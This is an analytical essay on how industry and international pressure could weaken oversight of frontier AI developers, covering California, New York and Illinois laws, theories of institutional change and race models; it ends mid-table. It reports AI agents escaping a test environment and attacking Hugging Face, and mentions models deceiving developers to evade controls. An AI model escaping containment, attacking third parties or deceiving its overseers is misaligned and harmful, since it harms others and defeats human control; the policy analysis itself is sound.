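# How external and commercial pressures could erode domestic oversight of frontier AI developers

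## What oversight consists of and what counts as erosion

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten of these companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In the past few years, governments have begun to write rules specifically for these companies because they worry that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on its own, or escape its developer's control.

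Domestic oversight means the rules, information powers, inspections and penalties by which a government supervises the developers within its jurisdiction. For EU member states, it includes EU law. External pressure on that oversight comes from rival developers abroad, foreign governments, and foreign rules and markets. Commercial pressure comes from the interests of the developers and of their investors, suppliers and customers. Neither is improper in itself, and a government that gives way to either may be correcting a bad rule. Erosion here therefore means only a loss of regulators' power to find and correct dangerous conduct, without a matching fall in risk or a better rule in its place.

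Statutes need a more precise threshold than "most capable". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to it.

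### The functions of oversight

Oversight consists of setting rules, obtaining information, testing or inspecting, and enforcing the rules. A government may do one of these well and another hardly at all, so the existence of a law is weak evidence that oversight is effective.

The currently favoured rules centre on the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandated transparency the right starting point because prescriptive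 rules can't keep up with the technology. On this view, a light rule may protect better than a detailed one that is out of date within a year.

California's SB 53 gives the state several sources of information about AI developers. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees working on these risks who report a danger. An incident must be reported only if it involves death or bodily injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls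 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's servers that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage could therefore qualify only under the deception clause.

That gap matters because such a break-in happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general used general investigative powers to ask about the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and that the company admitted to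 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told reporters that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Testing and inspection are the weakest oversight function in American law. SB 53 gives California no power to examine a model or enter a laboratory. Illinois goes further and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. A federal body evaluates models, but no statute requires developers to submit them.

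Enforcement depends on who may act and what they may ask for. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, so one elected official's priorities determine whether the law is enforced. The attorney general can also use older laws. The complaint against OpenAI cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, and seeks both money and a court order changing how the company tests its models. The order would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size, for which the $2,500 per violation reported in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) is trivial.

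### The rules in December 2026

Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's centre on regulation, says the three state laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. California's law provides transparency, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds an office to receive incident reports, and Illinois's law adds an audit. The RAISE Act also imposes a registration duty and a 72-hour limit for incident reports (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has the same limit (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

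| Law or arrangement | Covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Same two tiers as California | Publish a framework and register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
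| Illinois SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; the audit applies above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Companies that place such models on the EU market; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
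| US federal: White House accord of September 2026 | The companies whose chief executives signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | None (voluntary) |
| UK: testing by the AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | Give the institute access to models for testing | None (voluntary) |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 3%. A state can bring several violations in one suit, but it would need 300 at California's maximum to match the EU's.

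*Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) confirms that the United States still has no single comprehensive federal AI law and that the bills that would create mandatory duties have not passed. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Oversight may be stricter in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire external auditors. It also says that a proposed requirement for government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Oversight of this kind can end as quickly as it began, because no legislature has to vote to end it.

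### Where erosion can occur

Erosion is easiest to see in the text of a rule. A legislature can repeal a duty, soften its wording or cut the penalty, and anyone can compare the old and new versions.

Changes to a law's scope or timing are easier to overlook because they leave the duty itself unchanged. Lawmakers can change who has to comply, or from when, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Scope can also shrink without a vote. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a new federal contract could narrow the law. Technical change can also narrow the scope of a law that relies on a compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

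A regulator's capacity consists of its staff, skills, money and independence. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite government's lack of technical expertise as a reason to keep the scope of regulation small. The federal testing body, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the body's mission has changed and how departures among leaders and staff have affected its capacity and independence. These questions suggest where to look for erosion, but neither the law firm's forecast nor the name changes by themselves show that the body has become weaker.

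Enforcement can fade even while rules and staff remain, as when an office receives reports and files them but brings no cases. States have recently moved toward more enforcement. California has sued OpenAI, and New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### An invented example

Suppose a country requires its safety office to inspect every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release, and lets the office fine companies up to $1 million. In the first year, developers release ten models, all above that threshold. The office's 20 inspectors examine all ten, and the office fines two companies for withholding test results.

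Three years later, developers release 30 models. Much of the models' ability now comes from computing for longer when they answer, which does not count as training, so 15 of the 30 fall below the line. Twelve inspectors have left for better-paid jobs at the developers, and the remaining eight examine only five models. When a company withholds results, the office sends a letter. The largest developer's revenue has grown from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the maximum fine has fallen from 0.1% of its revenue to 0.01%.

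The share of new models that an inspector examines has dropped from all of them to one in six, although the text of the law has not changed. The threshold now exempts half of the models, and two thirds of the rest go unexamined because there are too few staff.

Whether this is erosion depends on the 15 models below the line. If they are weak models for narrow uses, the country has lost little by ignoring them. But some may be highly capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations and still outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They also note that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models and draws scarce inspectors away from the dangerous ones. A government that raised its threshold for that reason would exempt companies from the law but might well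 improve oversight.

### Telling erosion from justified revision

Judging whether a change is erosion requires a baseline to compare it with, an account of what protection it removed or added, and the reason officials gave for it. Showing that outside or commercial pressure caused the change takes separate evidence. The two questions are distinct because neglect or a budget crisis can erode oversight without any lobbying, and lobbyists are sometimes right to seek a change.

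New York's RAISE Act is a good test case. The legislature passed the bill in mid-2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million, where the bill had set $10 million, and the maximum for a repeat violation to $3 million, where it had set $30 million. They also replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group.

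Whether the amendments to New York's act eroded oversight depends on the baseline. The amended act is plainly weaker on penalties and scope than the bill the legislature passed. It is somewhat stricter than California's law, with a shorter reporting deadline and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The amendments did not reduce the oversight New York was exercising in early 2026, because no version of the act had taken effect.

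The amendments also had a mixed effect on protection. The core transparency duties survived largely intact, and the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The power to write rules may matter more than a large fine that nobody imposes, but the department has yet to show how it will use that power.

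Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair reason to rewrite definitions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan give a separate argument for moving away from compute because they prefer rules that apply to companies rather than models. But the trigger they suggest is a company's spending on research or computing, and a revenue test misses a developer that spends billions on training before it sells anything. Vague duties also don't explain a tenfold cut in the fines. Consistency with California does, but the two states' fines would also be consistent if both used the higher figure.

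Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. This establishes that the pressure existed and came before the changes, but it does not connect a particular company's request to a particular clause. The penalty cut looks like a concession, and the revenue test looks like a defensible revision that leaves a loophole. Neither change has yet eroded any oversight in operation.

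### Why cause is hard to show

Colorado faced several pressures at once, whereas in New York one stood out. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, a broader law not aimed at frontier developers, with a version based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the pressures on the state at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had each sued over the old law, though no court had ruled on either suit. A presidential order of December 2025 had also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

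Together, these pressures may have decided the matter even if each appears unnecessary under the usual test for a cause, which asks whether the result would have happened without it. If xAI had never sued, the federal suit and the threat to the funds might have been enough, and xAI's suit would have remained without the federal one. Perhaps legislators had also come to think the old law unworkable and would have rewritten it anyway. The pressures interact too, since a company can cite foreign competition in its own lobbying, and a government can take up a company's complaint as national policy.

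Some evidence of erosion never becomes public. Legislators who expect a lawsuit may leave a duty out of a bill's first draft, so comparing drafts will not reveal the omission. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From 2027 the state must produce an anonymized annual summary, which may help outsiders count incidents but not learn why the attorney general did not act on one.

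Comparing states helps a little. Illinois faced the same presidential order and many of the same companies, yet in July 2026 it enacted a stricter law than its neighbours', with an audit duty that no other state had. The order alone was therefore not enough to make a state retreat. But Illinois was adding a law that covers a handful of developers, while Colorado was defending an existing law in court against a company and the federal government, so the comparison doesn't show which of Colorado's pressures mattered most.

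## Theories of how regimes and institutions weaken

Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law under pressure from a company and the federal government. Political scientists have studied many such retreats in other fields. Scholars of international relations have asked why governments keep or abandon shared rules, and scholars of domestic institutions, chiefly welfare states, have asked how a law can lose its effect without being repealed. Neither group was studying AI, but both offer ways to describe what is happening to a rule and some guesses about what will happen next.

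### Change within a regime, change of a regime, and weakening

In international relations, a "regime" is the set of arrangements by which states manage a shared subject such as trade or money. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition, in which a regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that together let participants know what to expect of one another. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, stated as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts. Decision-making procedures are the usual practices for making and carrying out collective decisions.

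Krasner was writing about international relations, but the four parts also fit a domestic regulatory regime. In California, the principle is that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe, and the norm is that a developer should explain that danger to the state. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is a rule, and the attorney general's process for deciding whether to sue is a procedure.

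When a government alters rules or procedures but keeps the principles and norms, Krasner calls this a change within the regime. Shortening California's 15-day deadline to New York's 72 hours would be an example. If the state decided that developers owe it nothing beyond what they volunteer, it would abandon the norm and so change the regime itself. A regime weakens when its principles, norms, rules and procedures become less consistent with one another, or when practice increasingly departs from them. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken this regime, but because they act in secret, they don't openly dispute it. Iran challenged the regime itself when it approved the seizure of American diplomats.

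If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, they describe a quieter kind of weakening, in which a company accepts that it must answer a subpoena but then discloses very little. Weakening in Krasner's sense differs slightly from erosion, though. If a government openly replaced its inspections with a modest voluntary pledge, and the companies kept it, the regime would be coherent but less able to find danger.

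People can also disagree about which kind of change is happening. In the 1970s, industrial countries gave poorer countries special treatment in trade, which broke the norm of treating all partners alike. The industrial countries called this a temporary departure and insisted that the poorer countries would "graduate" from it as they developed. Speakers for the poorer countries saw a new regime based on redistribution. Krasner argues that behaviour alone can't settle such a dispute, because the answer depends on what the participants intended and accepted. The same question arises when a government postpones an AI duty. If it sets a firm date for the duty's return, that is some evidence that it still accepts the norm behind the duty.

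### Four explanations of regime change

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, gives four explanations of why international regimes change and applies them to the rules for the oceans and for international money. Applying them to a domestic rule extends that work. In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized country tests frontier models before release, and a larger country, home to the main developers, wants the test dropped.

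According to the economic-process explanation, technology and growing trade make existing rules obsolete, and governments adjust them because voters expect rising living standards. The larger country's demands would therefore matter less than the product delays and lost investment caused by the test. If these increased, the smaller country would change the test, probably by modernising it rather than abandoning it, since governments want workable rules as well as growth.

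According to the overall-power explanation, the strongest states make the rules, and the rules change when the balance of power shifts. On this view, the larger country can link AI to unrelated matters, such as tariffs or military protection, and the smaller one gives way even if it has a strong position in AI.

Keohane and Nye doubted that power in one area converts easily into power in another. A navy is of limited use in a dispute about exchange rates. If power within the issue decides the outcome, a dispute over AI depends on who controls the chips, data centres, models and customers. A country with a small army could then keep its test if it had many paying customers, while a military power that relied on foreign models might not be able to.

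Their last explanation, which they called the international organisation model, emphasises networks of officials, established norms and formal bodies, which are hard to dismantle once they exist. If the smaller country ran its test jointly with a dozen foreign testing institutes, officials in those institutes would have reasons to defend it, and the test could outlast a shift in power.

Different evidence would support each explanation. If the smaller country gives in after a tariff threat, that favours the explanation based on overall power. If it gives in after a threat to withhold chips, that favours the one based on power within the issue. If it relaxes the test without any threat, after its own hospitals and banks complain that they can't get new models, the economic explanation fits better. Keohane and Nye found that no single explanation covered all their cases, and advised starting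 with the simplest and adding others only where it failed.

Scholars disagree about how long a rule can survive a shift in power. Krasner reports the view of Susan Strange, a British political economist, that international arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest changes. On her view, an analyst should ignore the text of a rule and ask who gains from it now. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane argued that theories based on power fail to explain why regimes often change long after power has shifted, or why some last longer than others. Krasner also allows for such lags in his closing article, *Regimes and the limits of realism*, but he accepts that shared rules can't matter when each state cares only about its lead over the others. A government that sees AI purely as a contest for relative advantage would have little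 reason to keep a rule that slowed its own companies.

### One compute threshold, changed in four ways

Courts enforce domestic statutes, so a government that wants to be rid of one usually has to win a vote or find a way around it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, studied how this happened to American social policy. Hacker found that most programmes had survived but protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced as work and family life changed. Most researchers had concluded that welfare states were surviving attack, because governments had abolished few programmes. The loss of protection was partly inadvertent and partly strategic, since opponents who could not repeal a popular programme could still stop others from updating it. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, a commentary on a related chapter by Hacker, explains that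 repeal is hard because American politics has many veto points, which are places where someone can stop a bill. Opponents can use the same veto points to stop an update.

Streeck and Thelen's *Introduction* to the 2005 volume *Beyond Continuity* similarly complained that scholars of capitalist economies understated how much was changing, or classed every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. It listed five types of gradual change: drift, displacement, layering, conversion and "exhaustion", in which an institution slowly breaks down. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) kept all but exhaustion.

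A single rule can undergo all four. Suppose a national law requires an independent safety test before a developer releases any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. When the law takes effect, training a model that gives real help with a cyberattack takes 4 × 10^26 operations, so every such model is tested before release.

*Drift* occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. Suppose a law requires testing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a dangerous model takes 4 × 10^26 to train. If better training methods halve the necessary compute every year, the model takes exactly 10^26 operations after two years, so the law no longer covers it and any developer can release one untested. To restore the original margin after three years, legislators would have to lower the threshold to an eighth of its first value, or 1.25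 × 10^25. Mahoney and Thelen's example is Japan, where the governing party kept its advantage in the countryside by leaving electoral districts largely unchanged while people moved to the cities.

*Displacement* means replacing the old rule with a new one. The legislature might repeal the threshold and require a test from every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, or it might require only a published statement. Both are displacement, but only the second plainly gives up protection. New York's change from defining large developers by compute to defining them by revenue was also displacement.

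*Layering* adds new rules on top of old ones. Suppose a law requires a test for models above a threshold. The legislature keeps the threshold but exempts models sold only to government agencies, and a year later exempts those sold only to businesses. Each amendment looks small, but if the first exempts a fifth of the models above the threshold and the second another two fifths, only two fifths are still tested. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of school vouchers, which leave neighbourhood schools in place but may draw away the pupils and money that sustain them. Layering can also strengthen oversight, for example when a legislature adds a yearly audit to the test.

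In *conversion*, officials leave a rule's text unchanged but apply it in a new way. Suppose the law doesn't define "training", and a developer spends 0.7 × 10^26 operations on training a model and 0.6 × 10^26 on generating the artificial text that it trains the model on. The model needs a test only if the two are counted together, as 1.3 × 10^26 operations, because neither crosses the threshold alone. An official who reads "training" narrowly and counts them separately exempts the model without a vote. Officials can also turn a rule to another purpose, for example by using the safety test mainly to delay foreign models and protect domestic companies.

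Drift and conversion can look alike because both leave the statute intact while fewer models are tested. Conversion requires someone to exploit an ambiguity in the statute, but drift can happen simply because nobody acts. To find out whether drift was deliberate, a researcher would look for proposals to update the testing threshold and for the people who blocked them.

### When each kind of change is likely

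Mahoney and Thelen wanted to explain these changes as well as name them. They started from the premise that institutions distribute resources, so some people always have a reason to try to change the rules. How those people go about it depends on whether a rule's defenders can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Mahoney and Thelen adapted a table of these two factors from Hacker's work and paired each kind of change with the kind of actor who tends to bring it about.

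| | Little discretion in interpreting or enforcing the rule | Much discretion in interpreting or enforcing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders have strong means of blocking change** | Layering, by "subversives" | Drift, by "parasitic symbionts" |
| **Defenders have weak means of blocking change** | Displacement, by "insurrectionaries" | Conversion, by "opportunists" |

Opponents will try to replace a rule if its defenders can't block a vote and it is too clear to reinterpret. Mahoney and Thelen call people who do this openly insurrectionaries, a term that fits xAI in its suit against Colorado's old law. When defenders can protect a clear rule, opponents have to work around it by adding provisions at its edges. Mahoney and Thelen use the term subversives for opponents who follow the rules while waiting for a chance to get rid of them.

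Other tactics become possible when rules are vague. Opportunists use whatever openings an institution gives them, with no settled wish to keep or destroy it. If its defenders are weak, opportunists can convert it to other purposes. Parasitic symbionts need the institution to survive but act against its purpose. Mahoney and Thelen cite Kenyan fraudsters who could sell forged land documents only because buyers trusted real ones. An AI developer would be a parasitic symbiont if it advertised that its models had passed a government test while withholding the information that the test needed to be meaningful.

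Discretion can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it deliberately gave the commission weak powers. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly, until the United States had one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world. Enforcement of the same workplace safety statutes has varied widely from one president to the next. Enforcement of California's SB 53 could vary in the same way, since its penalties depend on an elected attorney general.

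The table fits a compute threshold less well. A number in a statute leaves very little discretion, and if its defenders can block repeal, the table predicts layering. Yet the hypothetical threshold was open to drift, since better training methods made it ineffective without any reinterpretation of the text. Mahoney and Thelen's own example of Japanese electoral districts has the same feature. Their table seems to describe drift through lax enforcement, which requires discretion, better than drift through outside change. A precise rule protects against officials who would read it narrowly but may become outdated faster than a vague one. Letting an agency move the threshold would reduce the risk of drift but leave more room for conversion.

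### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows several American reforms after their enactment, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and emissions trading. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a column about the book, describes these as reforms on behalf of the general public, without powerful groups behind them and often with powerful groups against them. Frontier AI oversight is similar because it protects everyone who might suffer from an accident, and almost none of these people know they are among those it protects.

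Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement between officials and interest groups and change the politics around it. In deregulating the airlines, for example, Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and the older ones rebuilt their networks, so returning to the old system would have cost many companies a great deal. Emissions trading gave power companies permits that had value only while the programme lasted. The tax reform of 1986 was much less durable. It closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but few groups had an interest in keeping loopholes closed, and later Congresses opened new ones.

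A programme's beneficiaries can also defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Lyndon Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise for Medicare, the public health insurance programme created in 1965, once they had its benefits. AI oversight is unlikely to get the same kind of support because, unlike Medicare recipients, people spared from a cyberattack by a safety test do not know that they have benefited.

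An oversight law may find defenders among people who invest in it. From 2028, Illinois's yearly audit requirement will give auditing firms a steady income. A developer that has already paid for compliance may want its rivals to have to pay too. But these groups will defend the parts of the law that benefit them, which may not be the parts that make oversight effective. An auditor has a stronger interest in keeping the audit compulsory than in making it thorough, especially if the company under audit chooses the auditor.

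### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change in most years, and then some change drastically. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

Shifts in political attention partly explain how regimes weaken. Legislators can consider only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to small groups of specialists, officials and companies, who tend to keep things as they are. An accident or a new way of seeing the issue can bring in outsiders, whose involvement attracts more attention. In the 1950s, for example, a federal commission, a friendly congressional committee and the industry largely ran American nuclear power among themselves. As public concern shifted from cheap electricity to danger, critics took the matter to courts,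 states and other committees, and in 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator.

The rest of the explanation is institutional friction, meaning the votes, vetoes and procedures that a demand for change must get through to become policy. In *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, Jones and Baumgartner find that differences in friction account for most of the pattern in their policy data. Suppose, for example, that circumstances call for one unit of change each year. A government with no friction makes that change every year, while one that acts only when the gap reaches ten units does nothing for nine years and then changes its policy by ten units in the tenth.

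The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that rules will be neglected for long periods and then corrected suddenly. A compute threshold might grow outdated over several years until a serious accident leads a legislature to replace it within weeks. The same mechanism could lead legislators to quickly repeal rules if a foreign breakthrough persuaded them that regulation was the main danger. The attack on Hugging Face brought a state attorney general into a matter that engineers had mostly handled themselves, but bills for mandatory federal duties still hadn't passed by December.

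Large changes can also start with isolated local decisions. Baumgartner and Jones note that American states took the lead on welfare reform and that Mississippi's attorney general promoted the legal theories behind the campaign against tobacco companies. Others copied them until the changes became national. New York and Illinois have already built on California's AI law in a similar way, and California's suit against OpenAI could become a model for other states. If a state won an exemption for its own companies, other states could seek one too.

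### Where the theories fall short

These theories are better at classifying change than at predicting it. Mahoney and Thelen acknowledged this problem in earlier work and meant their table to solve it, but the table needs inputs that are hard to measure in advance. After Colorado replaced its AI Act, it was easy to call the change displacement and say that the old law's defenders had weak means of blocking it. That would have been a prediction only if someone had judged the defenders' strength before the vote. Baumgartner and Jones's theory has a similar gap, since it suggests that a sudden change will come eventually but not when or in which direction.

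Theories of gradual change also concentrate on the people who reshape institutions. Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions "Bite"?*, objects that these theories underdevelop the influence of institutions themselves, and proposes studying when institutions counteract gradual change from below. For AI oversight, that would mean asking which rules have resisted pressure as well as which have given way. Cases where pressure failed are easy to miss because nothing visibly happens. The dataset that Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) assembled for *How Reform Happens* may help, because its 3,590 regulatory reforms from 189 countries between 2005 and 2022 include failed attempts.

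The domestic theories also leave open whose pressure matters most. Other theories address this question by examining capture by industry, competition between jurisdictions, and the structural power that companies have when a government needs their investment.

Most of the evidence comes from fields that change more slowly than AI. Hacker's account of welfare covers about three decades. Mahoney and Thelen open with Britain's House of Lords, which lost powers in 1911, gained life members in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. Airlines took years to rebuild their networks around deregulation, which gave them a stake in it. The hypothetical compute threshold stopped covering the dangerous model after two years, sooner than many legislatures would revise it and perhaps before auditors or anyone else had built a business around it that they would defend.

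## The argument that regulation loses the race

Competition with China is a common argument for regulating American AI developers lightly. On this view, if a safety rule slows American developers but not Chinese ones, a Chinese company will eventually build the most capable model. Americans will then live with the same dangerous technology, made by companies that no American regulator can inspect, and China will set the terms on which other countries use it. The United States will have lost its lead because of a rule that did little to improve safety.

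In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could lose the country its lead of six to nine months over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1, he had posted that President Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that post. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made the same argument in 2025.

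In May 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, which reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. That act is a competition law for large online platforms, and ITIF is objecting to foreign rules on American companies, so the figure is not an estimate of how much work an American safety law would require. But engineers documenting compliance with a safety law would have less time to improve models too. ITIF also expects the contest to last decades, and over that time a small permanent slowdown could matter more than one long delay.

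People who make this argument can accept every warning about dangerous models and conclude that the danger makes it even more important who builds them first. They also don't have to oppose all oversight, since Sacks warned against overregulation and Cruz against European-style rules.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and safety precautions slow them down. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team gains by skimping on precautions.

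A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each settles on s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity e raises s to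 1 and removes the risk.

The result also depends on what teams know about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is low. If every team knows every capability, the leader has to base its safety level on the size of its lead. When the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can catch up by choosing a safety level lower by Δ, and the leader can deter this by setting its own safety at Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead at full enmity (e = 1), and twice its lead at half that enmity. The table gives the risk of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

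| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when developers don't know where they stand in the race. Real developers are probably closer to the right-hand column, because each company can see roughly where it stands from published test scores.

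The model has no governments, but a rule is easy to add. Suppose country A requires full safety of its team in the top-row case, where neither of the two teams knows any capability. If country B's team stays at s = 0.5, A's team wins only when its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. B's team wins the other seven times, with a 50% risk of disaster each time, so the overall risk falls from 50% to 44%. A has given up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by six percentage points, which is what Sacks and Cruz fear.

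But B's team now faces a slower rival, so it can win often enough while cutting fewer corners, and its best choice rises to about s = 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and the risk of disaster drops to 12%. Even A does better by its own measure. Before the rule, its team won half the time and half of those wins were safe, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Now it wins a third of the time but always safely, for an expected payoff of 0.33.

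The race argument therefore depends on how the rival responds when the pressure on it eases. A rival that underestimates the danger, or expects the rule to disappear soon, would keep taking the same risks. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, which makes falling behind as damaging as possible.

### Strict or lax rules in two countries

A simpler game shows what would have to be true for two governments to end up with weak rules that neither wants. Each country starts with 10 points and chooses strict or lax oversight. Each lax country creates a risk of accidents that lowers each country's score by 2 points. A country that is strict while its rival is lax loses 5 more points by falling behind. The lax country gains points by leading, and the size of that gain determines what kind of game the two are playing.

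| | Leading is worth 4 points | Leading is worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 10 each | 10 each |
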